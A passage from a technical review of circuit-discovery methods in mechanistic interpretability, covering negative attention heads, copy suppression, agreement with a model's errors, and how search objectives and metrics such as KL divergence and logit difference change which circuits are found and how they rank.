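A score above 100% should therefore count as a departure from the model's behavior. Mueller and colleagues treat it that way in their circuit-model distance. They build circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges, and plot the share of the logit difference recovered at each size. Their performance ratio is the area under this curve, so a higher score at any size increases it. The circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and 100%, so recovering 150% counts as much against a circuit as recovering 50%.

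*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that the distance metric also has a problem with negative components. A search that correctly identifies a strongly negative component will include it even in small circuits, which lowers the share of the logit difference those circuits recover and so increases their distance from the model.

### Why probability can miss negative components

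Restoring a single negative head's original output on a corrupted prompt should make the correct answer less likely. But a probability can't fall below zero, so if corruption has already made the answer very unlikely, the head's effect will barely show.

Zhang and Nanda found that measuring effects on probability can miss a head that works against the correct answer in GPT-2 small. They corrupted IOI prompts by replacing the second mention of the repeated name with the other name, which reverses the correct answer. The original answer's probability fell to 0.03 on average. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads, which for a negative effect meant lowering the probability by about 0.027. One Negative Name Mover, head 11.10 (head 10 in layer 11), lowered it by 0.022, so it was not detected. To reach the threshold, it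 would have had to eliminate nearly all the remaining probability.

When they corrupted the prompts with random noise instead, the original answer kept a probability of 0.13, and they detected both negative heads. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the original answer's probability fell to 0.0005, and they detected neither head. They still found negative heads in that last case using logit difference, because a logit can fall even when its token is already very unlikely, and loss also avoids this problem.

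The problem is much smaller when researchers ablate a head in the intact model. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-2 small gives the right name an average probability of 49%, so that probability has plenty of room to rise when a negative head is removed.

### Copy suppression

A head that lowers the correct answer on one task can still be useful to the model. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied the other Negative Name Mover, head 10.7, on ordinary web text. They found that it mostly counteracts copying, in three steps:

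1. Earlier components predict a token that has already appeared in the text.
2. The head attends to that earlier appearance.
3. The head lowers the token's logit.

For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again. The head suppresses "love", which makes "war" more likely. On IOI prompts, the Name Movers copy the right name, so the same mechanism makes the correct answer less likely.

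Mean-ablating the head raised GPT-2 small's loss on web text. McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of predictions where the head had the greatest effect, which accounted for half of its total benefit to the loss, and classified 80% of the sample as copy suppression. They then removed everything the head does except copy suppression and compared the KL divergence with that from ablating the whole head:

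effect explained = 1 − (KL divergence with only copy suppression kept ÷ KL divergence with the head ablated)

The result was 76.9%, so copy suppression accounts for most of what this head does, though not all of it.

Because the loss is logarithmic, such a head can lower the average loss even if it usually suppresses the right token. In the table above, the head reduces Mary's logit from 7 to 5 on the first prompt. This raises the loss by 0.06 if "Mary" is correct but lowers it by 1.94 if "John" is. With these logits, the head lowers the average loss if "John" is correct more than about 3% of the time. The head can therefore lower the loss on general text but raise it on a task where copying nearly always gives the right answer.

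This resembles the hedging that entropy neurons do, but the head changes one token's logit instead of rescaling all the logits. McDougall and colleagues found that the head raises the output's entropy and reduces overconfidence, while most heads do the opposite. They suggested this as a reason such heads form but did not establish it. They also suggested that early heads learn to copy too readily and later heads learn to correct them.

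Later evidence partly supports that suggestion. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) followed three Pythia models through training. Early on, the models favoured the repeated name in IOI prompts. In the 160-million-parameter model, accuracy at choosing between the two names fell to 31.7%, even as its loss on ordinary text kept improving. Heads that copied the repeated name were already active, while the head that would later suppress it had almost no effect. Inserting that head's final parameters into the early model raised the logit difference from −0.75 to +0.85. Dahiya and Blondin could not tell whether the earlier copying caused suppression to develop.

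In these models, the suppressing head helps with IOI because it lowers the wrong name's score. Replacing its output with an average in the fully trained 1-billion-parameter model reduced the logit difference by 1.59, but the right name still outscored the wrong one on 99% of prompts. Whether a suppressing head counts as negative depends on both its mechanism and which token it suppresses.

GPT-2's negative heads also act outside IOI. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) identifies the same two heads in prompts about countries, where they mainly suppress the country instead of the answer. The mechanism can differ in other models. In the small transformers of *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), copying and suppressing heads work in parallel, so the suppressing heads can't be responding to the copying heads' predictions.

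### Correct agreement and error agreement

A circuit that never makes the model's mistakes misrepresents it, so *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* splits answer agreement in two:

correct agreement = the share of prompts the model gets right on which the circuit gives the same answer

error agreement = the share of prompts the model gets wrong on which the circuit gives the same wrong answer

A circuit that answers correctly where the model fails gets no credit for error agreement, and neither does one that makes a different mistake.

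The researchers examined three groups of tasks. On IOI, GPT-2 small chose between the two names. On the docstring task, a four-layer attention-only transformer chose from 14 candidates the next argument to describe in a Python function's documentation. The remaining tasks, from the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, were subtraction and multiple-choice science questions from the easy and challenging parts of the ARC dataset. For these, the researchers used six combinations of task and model, drawing on three models from 2024: Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B and Qwen-2.5 0.5B.

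They used mean ablation, resampling and optimal ablation on IOI and docstring, and resampling on the benchmark tasks. On IOI, they compared the manual circuit from Wang and colleagues with circuits from three automated methods. ACDC removes edges one at a time, EAP-IG estimates each edge's effect from gradients, and Edge Pruning learns which edges to keep. All three searches used KL divergence from the full model. These are the IOI results under mean ablation:

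| Circuit | Normalised logit difference | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC, 402 edges | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 edges | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The manual circuit nearly matches the model's logit difference but reproduces fewer than one in six of its errors. Choosing a name at random would reproduce about half of them, so all four circuits systematically pick the right name where the model picks the wrong one. The manual circuit contains both Negative Name Movers, so including these known negative heads is not enough to recover the errors.

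Edge Pruning's circuit scored 1.486, which means it favours the right name much more than the model does. A circuit can match the model's average score and still fail to reproduce most of its errors. Under resampling, Edge Pruning's circuits scored 1.002, almost exactly the model's value, but reproduced only 17.6% of the model's errors. Optimal ablation raised the manual circuit's agreement with the model to about 100% where the model is right, but lowered it to 10.0% where the model is wrong.

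The docstring results were more mixed. Under mean ablation, the manual circuit scored 1.017 on the normalised task metric, with 77.1% correct agreement and 35.8% error agreement. An EAP-IG circuit with 500 edges scored only 0.651, with lower correct agreement (65.6%) but much higher error agreement (69.4%). A circuit can narrow the gap between the two kinds of agreement by losing correct answers as well as by reproducing more errors, so a small gap is not always a sign of success.

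### Why averages hide missing errors

GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of the 100,000 IOI prompts in the study's test set. A circuit that reproduced none of these errors could still agree with the model on 99.1% of the prompts. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports 99.00% agreement for the published IOI circuit on new prompts, but this figure gives almost no information about whether the circuit reproduces the model's mistakes.

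An average KL divergence has the same weakness. ACDC removed an edge if removing it raised the average by less than 0.003. Suppose removing an edge reversed the model's answer on every prompt it got wrong, raised the KL divergence by 0.1 on each of those prompts, and changed nothing else. The average would rise by only 0.0009, so ACDC would remove the edge even though it accounted for all the errors.

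uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, had already argued for looking beyond averages. They compared the IOI circuit with GPT-2 small on a million combinations of an original prompt and a corrupted one. The average KL divergence was 5.15, but the worst was 14.64. A large divergence does not always mean a different answer, though. On the greater-than task, the circuit's top answer matched the model's in all ten of the worst cases.

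Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the gap also appears where errors are common. Gemma was wrong on 430 (38.4%) of the 1,119 ARC-Challenge questions used to find its circuit. On the test questions, a circuit with 1% of the edges reproduced 80.3% of Gemma's correct choices but only 54.4% of its errors.

Increasing the weight on errors to half of the total KL weight in ACDC raised error agreement on IOI from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered correct agreement from 98.7% to 91.0%. At the test set's error rate, this loses about 31 correct answers for each additional error reproduced.

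### Close calls and shifted logits

Errors may be harder to reproduce simply because their margins are small, so small changes in the logits can reverse them. To test this, the researchers paired each error with a prompt the model answered correctly and whose margin was within 0.1 logits of the error's.

Matching removed the gap in some settings. For Llama on ARC-Challenge, with 2% of the edges, correct agreement was 80.0% over all correct prompts but only 46.7% over the matched ones, below the error agreement of 54.9%. The original gap for that circuit is therefore poor evidence that errors pose a special problem. Gemma on ARC-Easy still had gaps of 15 to 21 points at several circuit sizes. Matching was inconclusive for subtraction because only 20 of the 56 errors had a suitable match.

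On IOI, the gap remained large, with the manual circuit agreeing with the model on 94.9% of the matched correct prompts and 14.8% of the matched errors. This may be because the model's preference varies from prompt to prompt due to influences the circuit leaves out. Replacing those influences with averages would move each prompt's result closer to the typical one, which favours the right name. The circuit would then choose the right name both where the model was narrowly right and where it was narrowly wrong.

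A circuit can also reproduce more of the model's errors without explaining them any better. Computing the replacement values for ablated components only from prompts that the model gets wrong made the IOI circuits reproduce more errors. But adding a fixed amount to the wrong name's logit reproduced at least as many errors and lost about as many correct answers. That shift contains no information about why the model fails on one prompt and not another, so a repair that does no better than the shift is weak evidence that the circuit was missing a mechanism.

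Shifting the logits can improve both kinds of agreement. For Qwen on ARC-Challenge, adding a fitted constant to each answer letter's logit raised error agreement from 38.5% to 62.8% and correct agreement from 59.3% to 70.3%. Part of the Qwen circuit's problem was therefore a consistent bias towards some letters, which a researcher can correct without finding its source.

### Restoring the missing errors

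The researchers searched 3,574 combinations of a head and a token position to find what the manual IOI circuit lacked. They rewarded additions that reproduced more of the model's errors and penalised those that lost correct answers or made the circuit larger. The final circuit added 63 head-position nodes to the original 26.

On 26,000 new prompts, error agreement rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while correct agreement fell by 0.41 percentage points, from 99.34% to 98.93%. The circuit reproduced 137 more of the model's 225 errors and 106 fewer of its correct answers. On another 5,200 prompts, correct agreement fell by 0.85 points, more than the 0.5-point limit the researchers had set for the search.

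Neither of two controls reproduced the full improvement. Random additions with a similar structure gave between 17.3% and 41.3% error agreement, so size alone explains some of the gain but not most of it. Error agreement was only 20.4% when the original circuit's logits were shifted towards the wrong name until its correct agreement matched the expanded circuit's. The added nodes must therefore supply information about which prompts the model gets wrong.

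The improvement also did not depend entirely on mean ablation. Under resampling, the expanded circuit raised error agreement from 40.9% to 60.9% and correct agreement from 91.4% to 97.7%. But it has more than three times as many nodes as the original, so reproducing more of the model's errors made the circuit considerably more complex.

### How one wrong name wins

In one of the recovered errors, Sara and Courtney go to the hospital, and the prompt ends with "Courtney gave a bone to". The correct answer is "Sara", but GPT-2 small ranks "Courtney" higher. The original circuit outputs "Sara", while the expanded circuit reproduces the error.

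The added heads carry information about the object, "bone", which changes what the S-Inhibition heads read from the second "Courtney". The S-Inhibition heads then make the Name Movers attend more to "Courtney" and copy it, rather than steering them away from that name. The heads that produce the wrong answer were already in the original circuit, but there they lacked the input that causes the error.

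The researchers tested this route on all 137 newly recovered errors. Inserting only the altered S-Inhibition signal into the original circuit produced the wrong name on 120 of them. Replacing the object information in the expanded circuit with information from a prompt about a "snack" restored the right name on 107. When the researchers held the S-Inhibition outputs fixed during this replacement, 68 of those corrections disappeared. The object therefore acts largely but not only through the S-Inhibition heads.

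Errors can also arise because five heads in the first layer alter how the model represents the correct name. This makes the Name Movers attend to it less and the Negative Name Movers attend to it more, and both changes favour the wrong name. Restoring this effect alone reproduced 35 of the 137 errors, so the Negative Name Movers can contribute to a mistake, but only when they receive particular input.

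Other studies suggest that the object matters more than the published circuit implies. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found that the circuit differed most from the model on prompts with romantic objects, such as a kiss or a necklace. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports that GPT-2 small failed on 93.3% of prompts about "the keys" but only 7.5% of the others. That study let the model produce any token, so many of the failures were probably tokens other than the wrong name. The "snack" experiment is stronger evidence because it changes only the object information inside the circuit, but it doesn't identify what it is about a bone that misleads the model.

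## How the metric used in the search changes the circuit found

Automated methods find a circuit by choosing which components to keep so as to optimise a metric, called the search objective. They usually remove a component if its removal barely changes the objective, and this happens before anyone evaluates the finished circuit. The choice of objective therefore matters even when researchers evaluate all the finished circuits with the same metric.

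### How each kind of search uses its metric

ACDC uses the metric as a threshold for removal. It starts with the full graph and works back from the output, one edge at a time. In the version that Conmy and colleagues recommend, it resamples an edge's value from a corrupted prompt, and removes the edge for good if

KL divergence without the edge − KL divergence with the edge < τ

Both terms compare the current circuit with the full model, and τ is a threshold the researcher chooses. A lower threshold keeps more edges. The threshold limits the damage from each removal, but the total damage can still grow over thousands of removals. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, ACDC used a threshold of 0.00063 to cut Pythia 1.4B's graph of about 81,000 edges to 2.6% of its size. The resulting circuit had a KL divergence of 0.50, nearly 800 times the threshold.

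Testing every edge separately is slow, so edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once from gradients. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, give its score for an edge as

score = (corrupted value − original value) · gradient of the loss at the receiving component

Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses a gradient to estimate how much the loss would change if an edge's corrupted value replaced the original. The simplest version of the search keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores. Hanna and colleagues' method, EAP-IG (for integrated gradients), averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted prompt and the original. The loss can be KL divergence or a task metric with its sign reversed, such as the logit difference. It can't be accuracy, which changes only when an answer flips, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

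Other methods train a mask, which gives each component an adjustable number *m*. Edge Pruning masks edges, while Zhang and Gao and colleagues mask nodes. Zhang's training loss is

loss = cross-entropy on the task + λ × the sum of σ(*m*) over all nodes

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so the sum smoothly approximates the number of nodes in the circuit. The circuit keeps a node if its *m* is above zero. Training lowers *m* whenever a node reduces the cross-entropy by less than it adds to the size penalty, and λ sets the penalty's weight. When Zhang raised λ fourfold, the average circuit in an unpruned vision transformer shrank from 20.6% to 7.5% of the nodes.

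### KL divergence and logit difference in ACDC

ACDC is a greedy search, meaning that it makes the best choice at each step and never goes back. This causes trouble with a metric that can rise above the full model's value. To maximise the logit difference, ACDC would remove an edge if

logit difference with the edge − logit difference without it < τ

The left side is negative for any edge that works against the correct answer, so ACDC removes such an edge however small the threshold is. Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC with this objective never recovered the Negative Name Movers in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit. With KL divergence and a threshold of 0.0575, it returned nine heads, all of them in the published circuit but none of them negative. It found the negative heads only when the researchers lowered the threshold to about 0.004. The resulting circuit had 443 edges and also included several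 heads that Wang and colleagues had not identified.

One possible remedy is for the search to match the model's logit difference instead of maximising the circuit's. The search would remove an edge if this doesn't move the circuit's logit difference much further from the model's. But the result then depends on the order of removals. Suppose the model's logit difference is 3.5 and an edge adds 1 to the circuit's, whenever the search reaches it. If the circuit is at 4.5 at that point, removing the edge gives a perfect match, so the search removes it. If the circuit is at 3.5, removing the edge would lower it to 2.5, so the search keeps the edge.

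During a single run of an early version of ACDC that maximised the logit difference on IOI, the circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, against 3.55 for the full model. Some of the smaller circuits that Conmy and colleagues found by optimising this metric had logit differences above 15. They also tried removing only edges whose removal changed the logit difference little in either direction. This rule should protect negative components, but on IOI it did even worse than maximising the logit difference.

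To measure the overall effect, Conmy and colleagues treated the published circuits for three tasks as correct. They scored how well each search separated the edges in those circuits from all other edges, over a range of thresholds. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would score 0.5. The task metric was the logit difference for IOI and docstring completion, and the total probability of valid years minus that of invalid years for greater-than. They ran the same comparison with Subnetwork Probing, an older method that trains a mask.

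| Search and objective | IOI | Greater-than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.853 | 0.982 |
| ACDC, task metric | 0.589 | 0.461 | 0.972 |
| Subnetwork Probing, KL divergence | 0.823 | 0.806 | 0.937 |
| Subnetwork Probing, task metric | 0.707 | 0.812 | 0.942 |

Switching from KL divergence to the task metric brought ACDC close to chance on two of the three tasks. Subnetwork Probing's score fell much less on IOI and did not fall on the other two tasks, so much of the problem seems to come from combining a signed metric with a greedy search. Scoring against the published circuits is unlikely to favour KL divergence, because those circuits were found using task metrics. However, the published circuits are incomplete, so a search can lose points for finding a real part of the circuit that they omit.

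On the docstring task, ACDC with KL divergence and a fairly high threshold found a 34-edge circuit very similar to the published one, but this circuit tended to prefer a wrong answer. Its average logit difference was −1.7, compared with 0.48 for the full model. The published circuit's logit difference was −1.6 when Conmy and colleagues kept only its specified edges. A search that maximised the logit difference found a 98-edge circuit with a logit difference of 0.32. This circuit also had a lower KL divergence than the 34-edge circuit, 0.67 against 1.2. Since the 98-edge circuit is almost three times as large, the comparison doesn't show which objective is better at a given size.

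### Objectives in gradient-based searches

Plain EAP cannot use KL divergence as its metric. It takes the gradient while the unaltered model runs on the original prompt, so the model's output is compared with itself. The KL divergence is then zero, its minimum, so its gradient is also zero and every edge scores zero. EAP-IG avoids this by also taking gradients on blends of the original and corrupted prompts, where the output differs from the original.

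Ranking edges by absolute or signed scores affects whether a circuit includes negative components. Hanna and colleagues rank edges by the absolute size of their effect. They note that choosing the edges with the highest signed scores would give a circuit that performs the task better, but would discard the components that work against the task. A gradient search based on the logit difference can therefore keep the negative heads that ACDC removes under the same metric.

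Hanna and colleagues tested EAP and EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 small, measuring what share of the model's task performance each circuit recovered. They compared both methods with activation patching, which measures each edge's effect directly and so has no approximation error. On IOI, with logit difference as the loss, activation patching quickly led to circuits that recovered more than 80% of the model's performance, while EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 60%. EAP-IG did not have this shortfall with KL divergence as the loss, so its circuits could do better on logit difference when the search optimised a different metric. Because activation patching succeeded with logit difference, the shortfall probably comes from the gradient estimates of that metric rather than the metric itself.

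Gradient methods can also fail for a reason mostly unrelated to the objective. They score each edge independently, so they may keep an edge leaving a head without keeping any edge into it. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges contained no working path, so nothing remained after Hanna and colleagues removed the disconnected parts.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports a similar failure in larger models on a copying task. The prompt gives a random sequence of words and then repeats the start of it, and the model has to predict the next word in the sequence. In Pythia models with more than 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits recovered 79–99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size recovered only 2–15%. The researchers attribute this to disconnected edges, which would make it an effect of the search procedure. Comparing two objectives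 is therefore informative only if the search procedure stays the same.

### Labels or the model's own decisions

A mask can learn to reproduce either the correct labels or the model's own outputs. Zhang's study of vision transformers offers the most detailed comparison of the two, although the objectives are not the only things that differ. Each circuit belongs to one image class, such as zebras, and Zhang describes three objectives for finding it:

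- *All labels*: choose the correct label out of 1,000, for images of zebras and an equal number of other images.
- *One class, by label*: decide whether the image shows a zebra.
- *One class, by the model's decision*: decide whether the full model would call the image a zebra.

If the model mistakes another animal for a zebra, the second objective rewards the circuit for correcting the mistake, while the third rewards the circuit for repeating it.

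Zhang measured the *shared core*, the set of nodes that appear in at least 90% of 100 class circuits. When the objective used all labels, the core contained 11.9% of the unpruned model's 74,160 nodes, or about 8,800. When the objective was the model's decision about one class, the core contained 2.66%, or about 2,000. Random circuits of the same sizes as these one-class-objective circuits would share only 0.19%. Zhang's explanation is that a circuit trained on all labels must also classify images from other classes, so every circuit needs the components that tell many classes apart.

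The objective also affects what a study would conclude about pruning. In a model with 90% of its weights removed, the shared core was 25.0% of the nodes when the objective used all labels and 3.11% when it used the model's decision. Pruning more than doubles the overlap between class circuits under the first objective and increases it by about a sixth under the second.

These figures don't isolate the effect of the objective, because the two sets of circuits also differed in how Zhang calculated the average values for ablated nodes and in whether LayerNorm could amplify what remained. Zhang therefore treats the comparison as a bound on the objective's effect. We also have no core size for circuits trained on one class by label, so we can't tell how much of the reduction comes from restricting the task to one class and how much from replacing the labels with the model's decisions.

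Zhang tested the effect of the labels more directly by training circuits on a rule that the model does not follow. The circuits had to classify images of one class as an unrelated class, for example labelling zebras as pizzas. They reached 92.9% accuracy on new images using 19.0% of the unpruned model's nodes. When Zhang assigned the labels at random, leaving no rule to learn, accuracy was close to chance at 52.5%. Training a mask can therefore create a new rule out of a model's existing components, as long as the rule is regular enough to learn. In the model with 90% of its weights removed, circuits trained on the true labels recognised their class more accurately than the model did (90.4% against 82.6%).

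Training a circuit on the model's decisions instead of the labels removes the reward for outperforming the model, and Zhang has independent evidence that the resulting circuits contain the parts of the model that a class depends on. Zhang removed 70% of a model's weights without retraining it, then restored some of the weights in one class's circuit. This undid 93% of the damage to the model's log-probabilities for the classes. Restoring equally many weights from random nodes or from other classes' circuits undid at most 42%. The test covered only circuits trained on the model's decisions, so it doesn't show that label-trained circuits would have done worse.

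Even with the same objective, training details can change the conclusion. When the images were in random order, circuits took up 1.46 percentage points more of the nodes in a model with 90% of its weights removed than in the unpruned model. When all the images of the class came first, the difference was 6.1 points. The shared core also appeared to triple after pruning, from 1.09% to 3.54% of the nodes.

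### Pruning to a target loss

Gao and colleagues prune each model to the smallest circuit that reaches a target loss, usually 0.15. A circuit that gives the correct answer a probability of 86% on every prompt has this loss. They train a node mask on a combination of task loss and circuit size, and freeze each deleted node at its average value on ordinary code. Using this method, they found that circuits in their weight-sparse models had, on average, about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in ordinary dense models that were equally good at predicting code. The ratio was roughly the same at every target loss.

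This is strong evidence that a few connections in a sparse model are enough to do each task. It is weaker evidence that the full model does the task that way, because the objective compares the circuit's outputs with the correct answers, not with the full model's outputs. A circuit with a loss of 0.15 meets the target whether the full model's loss is 0.01 or 0.5.

Another researcher replicated the work in February 2026 on three tasks in simple English. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two tasks, but the advantage was less consistent on the third. The researcher then tested whether a low loss could be misleading. In one real task, the model reads a phrase such as "when Rita went home," and continues with "she" or "he". In a nonsense version, the correct continuation was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The model had never learned this rule, but pruning still found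 a circuit with a loss below 0.05, using about 30 nodes compared with about 10 for a similar loss on the real task.

A mask has an adjustable number for every node, so choosing which nodes to keep is itself a form of training. The search can delete nodes that would interfere with a new rule and keep a set whose combined output happens to fit it. A low label loss therefore shows that the chosen nodes can produce the right answers when everything else is frozen, but not that the model normally uses them to do so. However, the nonsense task needed a circuit three times as large, so size is some evidence of whether the model really performs a task. A researcher could run the same search on a nonsense task and use the size of that circuit as a baseline.

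The replication also found that the circuit for the pronoun task omitted a step that the full model uses. In the full model, one attention head attended from the end of the prompt to the name. The circuit included this head but left out the nodes that direct its attention, so the head attended equally to every word. The circuit still gave the right answers because the nodes it kept were active almost only on names.

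Another test used prompts with two people, in which the pronoun had to match the first person's gender. In the prompts used for pruning, one person was always a man and the other a woman, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The full model was right on 81% of prompts where both people had the same gender, so it could not have relied on the second rule. Of 100 pruning runs that differed only in random starting point and data order, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun almost no probability when the genders matched.

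Matching the model's outputs would prevent a search from learning the nonsense rule, since the model never produces those answers. It would help much less with the two-person task, because both rules predict the same pronoun on every prompt the search used. A circuit that followed the wrong rule could still match the model on those prompts, so the search would need more varied prompts to distinguish the two rules.

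Gao and colleagues have evidence that doesn't depend on the loss. Ablating only the nodes in a circuit severely damaged the full model's performance. They also used their bracket-counting circuit to predict a failure. The circuit averages a signal over all the preceding text, so a longer list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The full model did fail on longer lists. A correct prediction about new prompts is much better evidence that the model uses the mechanism than a low loss on the prompts used in the search.

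### Putting accuracy first

Accuracy has no useful gradient, but researchers can still use it to choose which of several trained masks to keep. Sheng and Fu (2026) did this in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, with transformers they had trained to write the next step of short logical proofs in Lean, a programming language for proofs. Some proofs needed a single rule, such as combining *p* and *q* into "*p* and *q*", while others needed several.

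Their *core circuit* puts accuracy first. They train masks with cross-entropy and a size penalty, choose the one whose circuit most often produces exactly the right proof step, and use the loss only to break ties. Their *fixed-loss pruning graph* puts loss first. It ranks all the components and keeps the top *k*, where

*k* = the smallest size tested at which the circuit's loss is at most τ

Here τ is a loss budget for the whole circuit, unlike ACDC's threshold for each edge. The main experiments used a budget of 0.12.

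Sheng and Fu tested which conclusions held when they changed their method. They gave models three different kinds of initial training, followed by the same reinforcement learning, and ranked the three conditions by the share of components in their circuits. For the core circuit, the ranking stayed the same when they repeated the search. For the fixed-loss graph, it stayed the same whether they treated the two inputs that determine a head's attention as one node or two, but the ranking changed when they raised the loss budget from 0.04 to 0.08.

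Claims about which components two models share were much less stable. Sheng and Fu compared the ten most heavily connected heads in the circuits of a dense model and a sparse one. On prompts that both models solved, the average overlap was 0.67 (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one). However, many heads had tied scores, and the overlap was high because the software broke ties by the heads' position in the model. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03.

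Sheng and Fu never compare the core circuit directly with the fixed-loss graph, and the two draw on different sets of components. Each method gives fairly repeatable size rankings, but the results don't show whether accuracy and loss would select the same parts. Sheng and Fu do check the function of the accuracy-first circuit by ablating, in a sparse model, the nodes in the circuit for a multi-rule proof that are not in the circuits for its individual rules. Accuracy on the multi-rule tasks fell from 97.5–100% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the single-rule tasks stayed at 99.5% or higher.

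### A case where the metric mattered little

Two metrics can also lead to much the same result. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a base model with a version trained to follow instructions. They copied one component's output at a time from the trained version into the base model, and looked for the later components that turn an instruction into a response. They measured the effect both by the KL divergence between next-token distributions and by projecting the model's internal state onto a direction associated with following instructions. They describe the resulting patterns as qualitatively similar and report the KL results.

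Similar patterns are weaker agreement than identical lists of heads. Both measures are continuous, and neither depends on which token ranks first. If the components affect the output mainly by moving the model's state along that one direction, the two measures should largely agree. The example therefore gives no reason to expect accuracy and loss to largely agree when an amplifying layer or an entropy neuron is involved.

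### Different circuits that pass the same test

A search can return different circuits even if the objective never changes. In an extreme case, Chen and colleagues found two IOI subnetworks that shared only 4.1% of their edges. They argue that a language model can have several structurally distinct circuits for one task. Sheng and Fu note that the search penalized overlap. The result therefore shows that nearly separate circuits can pass the test, but not how much circuits would differ without the penalty.

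*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measures how much circuits vary between runs when the metric stays the same. It ran ACDC repeatedly on the copying task in five Pythia models, using fresh prompts each time and KL divergence as the objective, with no penalty for overlap. Two circuits found under the same conditions shared 80% of their combined edges in the smallest model and 39% in the largest. Zhang found similar variation in vision transformers. Two runs that presented the images in the same order gave circuits of the same size that shared about 65% of their combined nodes.

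This can happen when edges are redundant. If two edges form an OR gate, ACDC removes whichever it tests first and must then keep the other, so the testing order determines which edge stays in the circuit. The two possible circuits would behave identically, so any metric based on their outputs would score them equally.

The copying experiment suggests that many of the differences were of this kind. The researchers drew prompts from four ranges of word frequency, plus a mixture, and some edges appeared only in circuits for one range. When they added these edges to the core that all the circuits shared, the average gain in accuracy on the other sets of prompts was 81–97% as large as the gain on the range the edges came from. For example, edges that looked specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones. In the four larger models, a core shared by most of the conditions recovered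 at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue in the prompt. Direct ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different groups of components. The circuits for the two rules differed in both edges and behaviour, which makes the negative result for word frequency more convincing.

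These results are compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding, because a model may contain nearly separate routes to an answer even if an ordinary search usually returns variations on a common core. Chen and colleagues also used a looser test, which compared only the two names. A circuit that matches all of the model's probabilities must also match its choice between two names, but the reverse isn't true, so many more circuits can pass the two-name test. A stricter objective leaves fewer candidates, but there may still be more than one, as the 39% overlap under KL divergence shows.

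Researchers can separate the stable parts of a circuit from the arbitrary ones by repeating the search and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. On the copying task, this raised accuracy by about five percentage points. All three repeated searches found 57–82% of the edges shared by the circuits for every frequency condition, compared with 1–2% of the edges specific to one condition.

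## How often the metrics rank circuits differently, and how much is due to ablation and averaging

The conflicts described so far involve single components or a handful of circuits. To measure how common they are, *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* compares more than 200,000 pairs of circuits, each pair matched in size and task. It checks whether the circuit that scores better on a continuous metric is also the one that more often gives the full model's answer.

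### Pairs made by editing known circuits

The study covers fourteen tasks. Four use models trained on ordinary text: IOI, greater-than and acronym completion in GPT-2 small, and docstring completion in a four-layer attention-only transformer. The other ten come from InterpBench, a benchmark of small semi-synthetic transformers with known circuits.

For each task, the researchers made 120 to 180 variants of the known circuit by replacing anywhere from one component to 75% of the circuit with the same number of components from outside it. They scored every variant on one set of 100 prompts by KL divergence, logit difference and *probability difference*, which is the total probability of the correct answers minus that of the other candidate answers. On another 100 prompts, they measured how often each variant's answer agreed with the full model's, and used this as the standard for judging the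 three metrics. For the greater-than task, the standard was task accuracy instead, which counts any year above the starting year as correct.

The table shows how often the better-scoring circuit in a pair had the lower agreement when all ablations used resampling. The study calls such a pair a misranking, but "reversal" is more neutral.

| | KL divergence | Logit difference | Probability difference |
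|---|---|---|---|
| All fourteen tasks | 3.7% | 6.1% | 5.2% |
| Four tasks in ordinary models | 5.7% | 5.7% | 16.3% |
| Ten InterpBench tasks | 3.1% | 6.2% | 1.6% |
| Average loss of agreement in a reversal, all tasks (points) | 2.9 | 2.6 | 8.3 |

KL divergence looks like the safest of the three metrics by overall reversal rate, but this depends on the mix of tasks. In the ordinary models, KL divergence produced 2,879 reversals and logit difference produced 2,880. The docstring task accounts for 55% of the reversals under probability difference, and without that task, probability difference would have the lowest overall rate.

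The formula for probability difference may explain the docstring result. A circuit that gives the right argument a probability of 0.2 and wrong ones a total of 0.5 scores −0.3, so a broken circuit that gives almost no probability to any argument scores better, at about 0. Even the published docstring circuit gave the model's answer only 34% of the time under resampling, so scores below zero may well be common on this task.

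The study also uses the raw logit and probability differences, without comparing them to the full model's values. A circuit can therefore score higher on both by exceeding those values, which may account for some of their reversals. KL divergence and answer agreement both measure resemblance to the model, so they give the cleanest comparison.

Most KL reversals were small. The median loss of agreement was 1.0 percentage point in the ordinary models and 0.5 points on InterpBench. Losses of at least five points occurred in 333 of 50,535 pairs in the ordinary models and 1,138 of 155,986 on InterpBench, about 0.7% in each case.

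### Pairs produced by search methods

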